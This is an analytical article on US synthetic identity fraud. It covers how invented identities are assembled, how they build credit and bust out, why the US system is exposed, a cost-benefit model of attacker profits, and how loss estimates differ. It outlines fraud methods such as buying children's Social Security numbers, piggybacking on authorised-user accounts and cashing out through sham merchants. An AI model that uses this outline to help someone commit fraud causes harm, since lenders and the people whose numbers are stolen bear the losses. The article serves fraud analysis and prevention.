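# What Synthetic Identity Fraud Data Show About Automation and Attacker Profits

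## What synthetic identity fraud is and how it unfolds

Synthetic identity fraud means opening accounts in the name of a person who does not exist. The fraudster combines real and made-up details, often a real US Social Security number and a false name, and uses the resulting identity to borrow money with no intention of repaying it, or to claim benefits. Lenders bear most of the cost. The US Federal Reserve began a programme of work on the crime in 2018. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites one of the higher loss estimates, more than $35 billion for 2023, from the anti-fraud company FiVerity.

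### An invented person, and the crimes it resembles

In *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), the Federal Reserve defines the crime as combining fictitious and sometimes real information into new identities to defraud banks, government agencies or individuals. It gives the example of Sam, a made-up 30-year-old copywriter who is married with two children. Sam has an invented name and birth date, a post-office box for an address, photographs of other people on his social media accounts, and the real Social Security number of a five-year-old child, exposed in a data breach. The Federal Reserve calls this mixture of real and false details a "compilation". Other fraudsters invent every detail, or start from a real identity and alter a small part of it.

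In 2019 almost every expert defined synthetic identity fraud differently, and lenders recorded the same losses under different categories. The Federal Reserve therefore brought together twelve fraud specialists, who worked on a common definition from autumn 2020 to early 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) defines the crime as combining personal details into an invented person or organisation so as to profit, in money or otherwise, by dishonesty. Lenders can choose whether to adopt this definition.

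The 2021 definition is broad. It covers people who invent an identity to hide a bad credit history. It also covers what the specialists called "fraud for living", in which people who cannot get a job, a flat or an electricity supply under their own details use false ones and pay their bills. Schemes to default on payment are included too, as are identities used as cover for other crimes such as money laundering. Only the default schemes are designed to take money from a lender, so a count of the synthetic identities in a bank's books is larger than the number of thefts being prepared there.

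Synthetic identity fraud differs from two related crimes. Identity theft is the use of a real person's whole identity without consent. If a thief opens a credit card with a nurse's true name, birth date and Social Security number, there is a real nurse who sooner or later sees the debt and complains. In first-party fraud, people use their own identity, as when a man borrows $5,000 in his own name and never means to repay it. *First Party Fraud*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on financial risk, gives a similar definition that goes back to a 2014 consultation paper from the European Banking Authority.

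Firms disagree even here. SentiLink sells fraud detection to lenders, and under its *Synthetic Fraud Framework* the man with the $5,000 loan counts as a credit risk. The framework defines "first-party fraud" as manipulating details of one's real identity to get a loan, with or without a plan to repay. Synthetic identities are even harder to classify. *Defining synthetic identity fraud once and for all*, an article in Security Magazine, describes them as "third parties committing first-party fraud on fake identities" and points out that businesses often have separate procedures for first-party and third-party cases, neither of which fits an invented customer.

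Account-opening fraud is the wider class and covers any fraud that starts with an application for a new account, loan or benefit. It includes Sam's card and the card in the nurse's name, but not a purchase on a stolen card number.

### Four stages and what each one uses up

Each application or sign-up counts as one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A full scheme involves many attempts and a good deal of other work, and each stage uses different resources.

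| Stage | What the fraudster ends up with | What the stage uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | A plausible set of details | Leaked or invented data, a phone number, an email address, a postal address |
| First record | A thin credit file or a basic account | Labour for repeated applications |
| Build-up | Higher credit limits and further accounts | Months or years, money for repayments, documents, steady labour |
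| Cash-out | Cash, or goods that resell easily | The identity itself, and a share for merchants and other helpers |

The data needed for the first stage are cheap. The Federal Reserve's 2019 paper cites a price of one dollar for a stolen Social Security number. The most suitable numbers belong to people who seldom check their credit records, in practice children, elderly people and homeless people.

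The second stage depends on the credit bureaus, the companies that compile records of people's borrowing and sell them to lenders. When Sam first applies for a card, the lender asks a bureau about him, the bureau has no record, and the lender usually refuses. But the enquiry causes the bureau to open a file on Sam, which the next lender will find. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, sometimes one that specialises in risky customers, approves Sam. A refused application normally costs an attacker money and yields nothing, but the early refusals in this scheme are partly an investment because they help create a credit record. Some fraudsters aim for an ordinary bank account instead of a credit line because, as the Federal Reserve notes in *How is a Synthetic Identity Created?*, such an account lets them move money from other frauds with little scrutiny.

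Building up credit is the slow stage, in which the fraudster makes small purchases, pays on time and waits for the credit limit to rise. The fraudster can shorten the wait by adding the synthetic identity to the account of an established borrower, who may be paid for it. ID Analytics, a company that scores identity risk, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities gain a credit history this way. Some fraudsters skip this stage and take whatever the first lender offers.

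At any given moment, most suspected synthetic accounts look healthy. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites the credit bureau TransUnion's finding that lenders, on average, write off as uncollectable fewer than 30 percent of the probably synthetic accounts in a portfolio. The Federal Reserve considers the rest to be behaving well for now. Some may continue to do so, since people who commit "fraud for living" don't plan to default, but the figure doesn't distinguish these accounts from those that are behaving well only temporarily.

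The last stage is the bust-out, in which the fraudster draws every credit line to its limit and disappears. Turning the credit into cash takes helpers. In 2013 the US Department of Justice charged 18 people over a scheme that ran for ten years across 28 states and eight countries, using more than 7,000 synthetic identities and 25,000 credit cards. The ring kept 1,800 postal addresses, about one for every four identities, and set up 80 sham companies that used their card terminals to bill the cards for goods that never changed hands. It stole more than $200 million, or roughly $29,000 per identity before costs. The addresses, the companies and ten years of regular small payments were much harder to come by than the 7,000 invented names.

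Fraudsters use synthetic identities against government programs as well as lenders. One panelist at a 2017 meeting of experts said that a single state had paid out an estimated $200 million in unemployment benefits on claims connected with synthetic identities, according to *Highlights of a Forum* (2017) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

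### What an identity check can establish

An identity check is any test at sign-up meant to show that the applicant is real and is who they claim to be. A check may show one of these without the other.

US rules require a bank to collect at least a name, birth date, address and Social Security or taxpayer number before it opens an account, and to verify the customer's identity. All four are static facts that the applicant supplies, and for years banks had no quick way to check with the government that they belonged together. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which issues Social Security numbers, began offering a matching service in 2008, but it required the customer's written consent and usually took several days, too slow for lenders that approve applications almost instantly. Under a 2018 law, the SSA built an electronic version, which opened to a pilot group in June 2020 and to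 all eligible financial firms in February 2022, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024).

The electronic service returns a yes or a no on whether a name, number and birth date match the SSA's records. The SSA cautions that this does not verify identity by itself, Federal News Network reports. A match shows that the three details belong together, but not who entered them. Sam would fail the check because the child's number does not match Sam's name, but the thief with the nurse's complete details would pass. Experts the Federal Reserve interviewed for *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) expected fraud to shift towards ordinary identity theft once matching became common.

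Lenders also run statistical models that score applications for fraud. ID Analytics estimated that models built to catch identity theft failed to flag 85 to 95 percent of probable synthetic applicants. The company sells an alternative, so the exact range deserves some caution. A plausible explanation for the misses is that these models look for signs that someone is impersonating a real customer, and a synthetic applicant is an invented one.

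### Why the United States was exposed

The Federal Reserve says synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere because American identification relies heavily on fixed personal facts. It bases this claim on how the American system works, and its 2019 paper includes no counts comparing countries.

The Social Security number dates from 1936, when the government wanted a way to track workers' earnings and pay their benefits. Because each number was unique and seldom changed, banks, employers and other agencies began using it for their own purposes, and it became the principal identifier in credit reporting. According to the Federal Reserve, credit reporting law requires a bureau to open a file when a lender enquires about an applicant, even if no one has validated the identity. Lenders may then mistake the file for evidence that the person exists. The bureau also presumes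 that the first person to use a number is its rightful holder, so the child whose number Sam borrowed may not find out until applying for a student loan at 18, and then has to prove who the real owner is.

Social Security numbers became harder for lenders to check on June 25, 2011, when the SSA began assigning them at random. Until then, the first three digits reflected the state in the applicant's mailing address, and a list from the SSA showed which blocks of numbers it had already issued. A lender could notice a number from the wrong state or one that had not been issued yet. Neither check works for numbers issued since the change. The SSA says it switched to random assignment to protect the integrity of the system and to make the stock of about 420 million available numbers last longer.

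How much this reform contributed is uncertain. LexisNexis, a data company, found that identities whose first record anywhere was a credit bureau file multiplied after 2011 and rose by 800 percent in 2015, while the total number of new identities in the country hardly changed. That fits the timing of the reform, but data breaches and online banking were also growing in those years. ID Analytics estimates that nearly 40 percent of synthetic identities use a randomised number, so the reform did not contribute to the remaining 60-plus percent.

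Remote applications also helped the fraud spread, because applicants using invented identities did not have to appear in person. GAO links the spread to the financial system's move onto digital platforms. That move cannot fully explain it, because ID Analytics found that only about half of synthetic applicants came through digital channels. Some of the others applied in branches.

The lack of a victim to report the fraud probably matters most. Banks have traditionally learned of identity fraud from its victims, and GAO's panelists observed that a synthetic identity may leave none, so the fraudster has more time. A thief using the nurse's details has to spend quickly, before she reads a statement, whereas Sam's accounts can stay open for years. When he disappears, the lender's collectors search for a man who does not exist, and the lender often writes the debt off as ordinary bad credit.

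### Automation before AI agents

Synthetic identities are older than the internet. People used to commit this fraud mostly in person, and some were in debt or in trouble and wanted a fresh start. Computers made it easier to attempt.

Until recently, automation in this field meant scripts, bots and cheap labour. A script is a short program that repeats fixed steps, and a form-filling bot fills in and submits web forms with prepared details. LegitScript, a company that screens merchants for payment firms, describes software that generates email addresses by the thousand and lets fraudsters open accounts in bulk. Such programs work well when the steps are always the same, but a person had to step in when something unexpected happened, such as a website changing its layout or a bank employee phoning with a question. Larger operations hired people for that work. An AI agent, meaning an AI system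 that carries out a many-step task with little human direction, could take over some of it. The Federal Reserve makes a similar point about scams, where generative AI means the fraudster no longer has to answer each target by hand.

This history makes the crime a good test of what happens when attempts become cheaper. The cost of an attempt fell several times before AI agents existed, as breaches put hundreds of millions of personal records into circulation, banks began to accept online applications, and software automated the typing. Outsiders can observe the prices of many of the inputs. Software also greatly speeds up some steps of a scheme and barely affects others, so an analyst can look for the limiting factor, the input whose scarcity determines how much fraud takes place. Software can submit a thousand applications in an afternoon, but a credit file still needs three years to build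 a three-year record of punctual repayments. Cheaper sign-ups therefore lower costs both for the fraudster who takes the first small credit line and for the one who waits for a large one, but only the first can turn them into more payouts straight away.

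## How to calculate whether an attack pays

A fall in the price of sign-ups can make a losing scheme profitable, or add a few dollars to one that already earns thousands. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate of which will happen. A fuller calculation also needs the upfront costs, how long a payout takes to arrive, the number of competitors, and the supply of people who can turn a payout into cash.

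### The profit on one attempt

The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that end in a payout. The payout, V, is the money or goods that a successful attempt yields. The cash-out loss, k, is the share of V that goes on commissions, seizures and discounts before the fraudster holds usable cash. The cost per attempt, c, is everything the fraudster spends on one application, including labour. An average attempt therefore brings in p × V × (1 − k), its expected take, and it pays when

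p × V × (1 − k) > c

When the two sides are equal, the scheme breaks even.

An attack's average profit has to include the failed attempts. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argue that a large-scale attack must be profitable on average, and that a few lucrative cases are not enough. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

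Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the same condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain across all attacks, including those that fail. His C covers finding victims and turning access into money, part of which is included in k here. He also rejects the common assumption that online attacks are practically free, arguing that spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic if it cost nothing to send.

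The cost per success is c, the cost per attempt, divided by p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one application in 100 ends in a payout and each application costs $5, each success costs the fraudster $500 on average. The attack pays when this cost is less than V × (1 − k), the usable cash from one success. A lender that halves p therefore doubles the attacker's cost per success, even if the cost per application stays the same.

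### Two invented schemes

Suppose software cuts the cost of an attempt from $5 to $0.50. All the numbers in this example are invented. Scheme A takes a small sum from each new account immediately, and Scheme B builds up a large credit line before taking any money.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (p) | 1% | 2% |
| Payout (V) | $300 | $15,000 |
| Cash-out loss (k) | 20% | 40% |
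| Expected take per attempt | $2.40 | $180 |
| Profit per attempt at c = $5 | −$2.60 | $175 |
| Profit per attempt at c = $0.50 | $1.90 | $179.50 |
| Cost per success at c = $5 | $500 | $250 |
| Cost per success at c = $0.50 | $50 | $25 |
| Usable cash per success | $240 | $9,000 |

Scheme A loses money at $5 an attempt but earns $1.90 an attempt at $0.50. Scheme B already earned $175 an attempt at $5, and the lower cost raises its profit by less than 3 percent. Both schemes save $4.50 per attempt, but the old cost was about twice the expected take in Scheme A and less than 3 percent of it in Scheme B. Reducing c matters most where c is a large share of the expected take.

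This comparison keeps the number of attempts fixed, but a fraudster with $1,000 to spend could make 200 attempts at the old price and 2,000 at the new one. In Scheme B, that would raise the profit from $35,000 to $359,000 if nothing else limited the fraudster. But 2,000 attempts would produce 40 successes and $600,000 of credit to turn into cash. If the fraudster's helpers can handle only four successes a year, 200 attempts are already enough, and the lower price just saves $900 a year.

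### Fixed costs and waiting

Some costs, such as software, equipment and the time spent learning the trade, arise only once, before the first attempt. If these fixed costs total F, the fraudster recovers them after F ÷ (p × V × (1 − k) − c) attempts. With an F of $5,700, Scheme A breaks even after 3,000 attempts at $0.50 each, but never does at $5. Scheme B needs 33 attempts at $5 and 32 at $0.50. Fixed costs are easier to recover when an attack can be repeated many times, and Herley argues that cybercrime becomes a lasting problem only when attackers can spread their one-time costs in this way.

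Delay also reduces profit, because a fraudster who waits two years for a payout could have put the same money and time into something quicker. The usual correction is to divide the expected take by (1 + r)^t, where t is the wait in years and r is the yearly return available elsewhere. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) applies a similar discount to mass attacks on computers. Its attackers pay a large sum up front for each new method and a smaller running cost afterwards, while the number of vulnerable computers shrinks as owners install security updates. The nearest equivalent to that shrinkage in a slow credit scheme is the risk that a lender closes the account before the bust-out, which lowers p.

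Suppose Scheme B takes two years and the fraudster could earn 50 percent a year elsewhere. The expected take of $180 is then worth $80 today. Suppose also that one application in ten leads to a first account, and that keeping each of these accounts in good standing costs $200. That adds $20 to the cost of an average attempt. The profit falls to $55 at the old application price and $59.50 at the new one, so the price cut now raises profit by 8 percent. Scheme B is more sensitive to the application price than it first appeared, but still far less sensitive than Scheme A.

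The $200 per account is tied up until the bust-out, and the fraudster may never get it back. On these numbers, one account in five pays out. A fraudster who builds up ten accounts has about an 11 percent chance of no payout, and would find this out only after spending two years and $2,000.

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) gives a harsher example, in which an attacker starts with $10,000, each attack costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. The attacker has a roughly 60 percent chance of running out of money before the first success, even if the attacks are profitable on average. People with little money may therefore prefer frequent small payouts to a scheme with a higher average return.

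### Attacking everyone or choosing targets

The profit on one attempt also depends on how its cost changes with the number of attempts. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. Spam is scalable because sending twice as many messages costs only a little more. The reward from a scalable attack grows in proportion to the number of people attacked, while the cost grows more slowly. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley told a workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

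Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need a higher V. They depend on wealth being concentrated and valuable targets being visible, and they ignore everyone else. Herley gives the example that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, so most people never face an attack that requires individual effort.

Synthetic identity fraud has both scalable and non-scalable costs, because bots can automate the sign-ups but each identity must still be built up individually. Building up an identity lets a patient fraudster raise the value of an ordinary account instead of searching for a rich target, an option Herley's targeted attacker lacks.

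In the 2012 paper, Herley works out how common good targets must be. He calls a target viable if attacking it yields a net gain, G, while an attack on any other target loses its cost, C. If d is the share of targets that are viable, attacking everyone pays when

d > C ÷ (G + C)

If 1 percent of targets are viable, for example, G has to be more than 99 times C. For someone who attacks everyone, d equals p and G is V × (1 − k) − c, so this becomes the earlier condition, p > c ÷ (V × (1 − k)). In Scheme A, the success rate has to exceed 2.1 percent when an attempt costs $5, but only 0.21 percent when it costs $0.50. At the assumed rate of 1 percent, the attack pays only at the lower cost.

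Attackers who cannot profit from attacking everyone have to guess which targets are viable, and viable targets are hard to pick out when they are rare. In Herley's example, an attacker's gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. When one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy attacks 81.8 percent of the viable people and 18.2 percent of the others. When one in 100 is viable, the most profitable strategy attacks 34 percent of the viable people. The number of successes therefore falls about 24-fold when viable targets become ten times rarer.

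"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" (Herley, 2012) argues that an outlandish story saves scammers work. An opening email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence, so a scammer wants replies only from the most gullible people. A story about Nigerian millions puts off nearly everyone else.

Rarity protects lenders less than it protects individuals, because a fraudster who finds one lender with weak controls can apply there repeatedly under different names until the lender notices.

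### Why competition lowers the success rate

Scheme A's profit of $1.90 per attempt would attract other fraudsters to the same lenders, which would see more fraud and tighten their controls. If V, k and c stayed the same, newcomers would have a reason to join until p fell from 1 percent to about 0.21 percent. A payout would then take 480 attempts instead of 100, and the average fraudster would only recover the value of the time and money put in.

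In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compare phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into revealing their passwords, to a fishing ground open to every boat. As long as the average phisher earns more than in other available work, more people join and existing phishers work harder. The average return falls because stolen money is no longer there for others to steal, and people who have lost some become more careful with the rest. Growth stops when the average return equals the average cost. *Small World* similarly finds that several attackers competing for victims in a finite population always extract less together than one attacker would alone, and that the shortfall grows as victims become rarer.

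A phisher who finds a cheaper method profits only until others adopt it. Barriers to entry can extend those profits, but perhaps only briefly. Herley and Florêncio cite a study of English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships between 1625 and 1630. Danger and poor information about Spanish cargoes kept rivals away at first, but the extra profits disappeared within four years.

Herley and Florêncio also conclude that total losses fall as phishing becomes easier, because each cut in costs draws in more phishers and depletes the pool further. Whether this holds for a given fraud depends on how much an attempt costs to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the average take per attempt is $10 when attempts are very rare and falls by $1 for every 1,000 attempts a month. People join until the average take equals the cost of an attempt.

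| Cost per attempt | Attempts a month | Total take a month |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2,000 | $16,000 |
| $5 | 5,000 | $25,000 |
| $2 | 8,000 | $16,000 |

Losses rise as the cost falls from $8 to $5, then decline as it falls further. Herley and Florêncio accept that losses can rise this way when costs are high or when something keeps newcomers out. They believe phishing had already passed the peak by 2008, and cite a survey in which 66 percent of people had received phishing emails. By contrast, nobody ran Scheme A at $5 an attempt, so its losses start at zero and a price cut can only raise them at first.

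Their evidence on earnings is suggestive but thin. They estimate US phishing losses at about $61 million a year and divide by the 113,000 participants another research team counted in an online criminal market, which gives about $540 each. They say their loss estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The participant count is also a poor guide to the number of phishers, since one person can use several names and many participants may have been selling other things.

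The number of attempts is a poor measure of profit because attackers compete. Attempts can rise because a scheme has started to pay or because more people are sharing the same money. The two cases differ in p, which is likely to hold steady while a scheme is new and fall once it is crowded.

### Helpers as the limiting factor

Stolen passwords are the best-studied example of a cheap input that has little effect on the amount of fraud. US rules limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, usually to $50, and banks can reverse most such transfers. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that a thief with a stolen password can therefore move the money but has trouble keeping it.

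The usual solution is a money mule, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on, often believing it is a real job. Suppose a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps a 10 percent commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service whose payments cannot be reversed. When the bank discovers the fraud, it returns the $9,000 to the victim and takes it back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 in debt, the same amount the thief gained.

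In the formula, the $900 commission is part of k, which here is 10 percent. The thief's greater difficulty is finding a steady supply of new mules, because most handle only one transfer. Florêncio and Herley cite researchers who found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days in data stolen by a single botnet, a network of infected computers. At that rate, using every password would take about 300,000 mules a year. A Cisco security report estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that the available mules could use.

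Prices also suggest that stolen bank credentials are hard to turn into money. Sellers offered them for at most about 5 percent of the money in the accounts, and few thieves would accept so little if they could easily empty the accounts themselves. These were asking prices, however, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of anyone observing a completed sale.

The abstract of *Phishing and Money Mules* calls mule recruitment the "true bottleneck in online fraud". If that is right, halving the number of stolen passwords could leave losses unchanged, since thieves would still have more than they could use.

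The same reasoning applies to any scheme with several stages. The number of payouts in a year cannot exceed either p times the number of attempts or the number of payouts that helpers can turn into cash, so the smaller number sets the limit. In Scheme B with four helpers, an attacker gains more from a fifth helper than from free applications. Two signs that an input is not the limiting factor are that fraudsters hold large unused stocks of it and that they sell it for a small share of what it could eventually yield.

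Synthetic identities may ease the shortage of mules. Florêncio and Herley thought thieves would find it difficult to replace mules with bank accounts under false names on a large scale, because opening an account required official identification and a visit to a branch with cameras, and because banks quickly froze accounts that received stolen money. Remote applications avoid the branch visit, and some fraudsters already use synthetic accounts to move money from other frauds. If synthetic accounts became cheaper to create, those other frauds could also increase.

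Florêncio and Herley studied thefts from the accounts of American consumers and did not claim that their conclusions held elsewhere. When a fraudster borrows in an invented name, there is no real account holder to dispute the transactions, so the scheme may depend more on merchants and resellers than on mules, as it did for the ring with 80 sham companies.

### Criminals who gamble, copy and avoid work

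The formula describes an attacker who knows p, V, k and c and acts on them. Many criminals know none of these numbers, and their estimates are often wrong. Herley and Florêncio accept this, and compare phishers to gold rush prospectors, who hope for the best return and mostly get the average one. Press stories about easy money encourage beginners to think their poor results will improve.

An overconfident attacker can earn far less than he expects. Herley describes one who believes viable targets are ten times more common than they are, that a success pays five times more than it does, and that he can tell good targets from bad with 99 percent accuracy when the true figure is 90 percent. That attacker takes in almost 7,000 times less than he expected.

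Herley and Florêncio reply that a market does not need well-informed participants. People who lose money eventually leave, but a fraud can continue as long as newcomers replace them. Experienced phishers may earn more by selling tools and services to optimistic beginners than by phishing. If they are right, the formula is still useful for judging which schemes can support people for years, but less useful for predicting which schemes people will try. A scheme that loses money on average can still produce many attempts, each of which costs the lender something to process.

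Attackers can also make up for some of their ignorance by copying. Florêncio and Herley observe that other criminals quickly adopt any method that works, since nobody can protect an invention in this trade. Once one person finds a profitable scheme, by calculation or by luck, others who notice it can copy it without estimating p. Because schemes spread by copying, one can remain unused for months after it becomes profitable and then spread within weeks.

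The most serious of these objections is that attackers avoid effort, and Allodi and colleagues have the best data on it. They start from earlier findings that mass attackers on the web exploit about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases. Attackers who took every profitable opportunity would presumably exploit many more. Allodi and colleagues assume that attackers are "work averse", meaning that they will not develop a new method while an old one still works well enough.

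The model predicts that mass attackers will stick to one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records from the security company Symantec covering two million attack signatures, the traces security software uses to recognise an attack, support these predictions.

The effort of switching schemes is a fixed cost. Suppose fraudsters already earn $1.50 per attempt from a familiar scheme, and Scheme A would earn them $1.90 after a switch that costs $5,700 in time and tools. The extra $0.40 per attempt repays the switch only after 14,250 attempts. While the familiar scheme still works, staying with it may be sensible, even though Scheme A would be profitable. An analyst should compare a newly profitable scheme with what the same people earn now, rather than with zero.

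Mass attackers also usually buy their tools or take them from a shared pool instead of building them. One person can then pay the fixed cost for many others, and the delay ends when somebody offers a ready-made version. Cheaper programming should in principle shorten the delay, but so far the effect seems small. According to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas studied the early impact of AI-assisted coding on the cybercrime business and found little change. The article adds that much of the low-skilled work was already automated, which would leave less for cheaper code to improve.

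## How to read the loss figures

An analyst has to use lenders' losses to estimate a realistic payout, V, for the profit calculation. Published totals for the United States range from less than $3 billion a year to more than $35 billion. Part of the gap exists because companies count different things as synthetic identity fraud. The rest comes from disagreement about which borrowers are invented.

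### Four ways to count one fraud

Suppose Sam, the invented copywriter, has a credit card with a $10,000 limit and an outstanding balance of $2,000. The exposure is $10,000, the most he could borrow on the card, but the lender has lost nothing yet. Then the fraudster draws the remaining $8,000 and stops paying. US lenders normally write off card debt after 180 days without payment, at which point the lender records a charge-off of $10,000. If a collection agency buys the debt for $300, the net loss is $9,700.

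The charge-off is the closest of these amounts to V. The fraudster keeps less than this because helpers take a share, k. The loss occasionally exceeds the credit limit because some fraudsters draw the same credit line twice.

Two other measures count cases instead of dollars. The attempt rate is the share of applications that come from synthetic identities. If Sam sends five of the 1,000 applications that a group of lenders receives in a week, the attempt rate is 0.5 percent, or 50 basis points, even if every lender refuses him. The share of reported fraud is the percentage of reported fraud cases that lenders label synthetic. If the same lenders report 50 frauds that week and label five of them synthetic, the share is 10 percent. If they report five synthetic frauds again the next week but only 20 others, the share doubles to 20 percent, even though the number of synthetic cases has not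 changed.

### Why lenders record the loss as bad debt

Because no victim complains, Sam's default looks to the lender like that of a real customer who went bankrupt or managed money badly. Lenders classify such debts by their own rules, and the Federal Reserve notes that some record them as credit losses and others as fraud losses. An investigation might show which it was, but a lender that has just lost $10,000 may not want to spend more on one. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* adds that recording synthetic cases together with ordinary identity theft also hides the problem from lenders.

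The wrong label also makes the next fraud easier. As the Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* points out, a fraudster can reuse an identity if no lender has attached a fraud note to it. Lenders train detection software on past cases, and software trained on mislabelled accounts will treat a synthetic customer's behaviour as normal. The fraud department may also get a small budget because it sees only a small loss.

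A fraudster can have the bad debt removed from the credit report by claiming that it resulted from identity theft, a practice known as credit washing. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026) puts the written-off debt missing from US credit reports after unusual removals at $31.1 billion at the end of 2025, up from $24.4 billion a year earlier. About 7 percent of it, $2.2 billion, was removed after requests from consumers, up from $923 million. Real victims of identity theft use the same procedure, so neither amount is a fraud total. However, some of the removals do seem to hide bad credit risks. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that lenders soon write off 12.5 percent of accounts opened after such a removal, against 3.7 percent of comparable accounts.

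Misclassification therefore lowers lenders' own fraud counts. Companies that estimate the uncounted fraud use statistical models, which can err in either direction. Careful fraudsters imitate people who are new to credit or new to the country, so a model that flags this profile will also flag some real immigrants and 18-year-olds. Their ordinary defaults are then included in the estimate of synthetic fraud losses.

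### The $6 billion and $20 billion estimates

The consulting firm Auriemma Group estimated that synthetic identity fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, with an average charge-off of more than $15,000 per case. It attributed up to 20 percent of that year's credit losses to this fraud. The Federal Reserve, which quotes these estimates, says that the $6 billion leaves out auto lenders and merchants' losses on store cards. The Federal Reserve doesn't describe how Auriemma decided which defaulters had synthetic identities. If the figures are consistent, they imply fewer than 400,000 cases and at least $30 billion in total credit losses.

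The $20 billion figure comes from a 2021 report by FiVerity, the company behind the $35 billion estimate for 2023. The Federal Reserve cites the $20 billion as the annual cost to the payments industry and adds that many experts think it is too low, because lenders misclassify so much of the fraud. The $6 billion and $20 billion figures are private companies' estimates, though readers can easily mistake them for official statistics because the Federal Reserve has repeated both. They also come from different publishers, so the difference between them reflects the change of source as much as a change in fraud.

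A range of $20 billion to $40 billion also circulates. FiVerity's 2021 figure matches its lower end, and the later $35 billion figure falls inside it. Nobody can check such a range without knowing who published it, when, and which kinds of credit it includes, so an analyst should leave it out.

FiVerity also estimates that the average bust-out yields $90,000. Dividing $20 billion by that amount gives about 220,000 bust-outs, fewer than Auriemma's figures imply. The larger total therefore seems to come from larger cases rather than more of them.

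Loss figures may be per account or per identity. Auriemma's "case" could be one account or one identity with several accounts. The ring that US prosecutors charged in 2013 stole about $29,000 per identity but about $8,000 per card, because each identity held between three and four cards on average. The profit formula uses the payout from one successful application, so the amount per card is the better match. An analyst who uses the amount per identity has to count all the applications made in that name.

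In Scheme B, the slow credit scheme from the profit calculation, 2 percent of attempts succeed and cash-out takes 40 percent of the payout. The expected take per attempt is $96 if the payout V is $8,000 and $1,080 if it is $90,000. Even $96 is 19 times the $5 cost of an application, so cheaper applications add little to the profit of a slow scheme whichever payout is used, at least before counting upkeep and waiting.

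### Losses on unsecured credit

The research firm Datos Insights covers only unsecured credit, meaning lending without collateral, such as credit cards. Its $1.8 billion figure for 2020 comes from a report that TransUnion sponsored when the firm was called Aite Group. According to TransUnion, Aite expected in that report that losses would grow to $2.42 billion in 2023. In a newer study with Mitek, which sells identity verification, Datos Insights puts the 2025 loss at $2.94 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*.

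The article also mentions growth of about 16 percent a year. The two loss figures imply only about 10 percent. At 16 percent, $1.8 billion would have grown to $3.8 billion in five years. The 16 percent may describe a forecast or a broader kind of fraud.

Aite forecast that losses would grow about 10 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. Extending that growth for two more years gives about $2.95 billion, almost the same as the published $2.94 billion for 2025. This may be a coincidence, but the figures would also match if the firm had extended its old model instead of measuring losses again, so the 2025 figure is weak evidence that losses rose after 2020.

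### Whether TransUnion changed its method

TransUnion has changed its method at least once. Until early 2023 it reported outstanding balances, the amounts that suspected synthetic borrowers owed. TransUnion put these at $1.05 billion in the third quarter of 2018 and $855 million two years later. By August 2023, TransUnion (2023) was reporting exposure, which it defines as all the credit that synthetic identities could draw on through car finance, bank cards, store cards and personal loans without collateral. Balances stood at $1.3 billion at the end of 2022, while exposure was $2.7 billion in TransUnion's current series.

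The older measure also produced a much higher number. TransUnion's *2023 State of Omnichannel Fraud Report* (2023) gives outstanding balances of $4.6 billion "in 2022", 27 percent more than in 2020. That total appears to be the sum of four quarterly balances. A 27 percent rise to $4.6 billion implies about $3.6 billion for 2020. The balances for the first three quarters of 2020 add up to $2.76 billion, which leaves $0.86 billion for the fourth quarter, almost the same as the third. On this reading, TransUnion counted a debt four times if it stayed unpaid all year.

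Since 2023 the definition and the four types of credit have stayed the same, but TransUnion has revised its past figures downwards.

| Date | Exposure as first published | Exposure in a later report |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Nearly $3.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| End of 2023 | $3.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Mid-2024 | $3.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| End of 2024 | $3.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
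| Mid-2025 | $2.7 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $2.6 billion | |
| Mid-2026 | $2.4 billion | |

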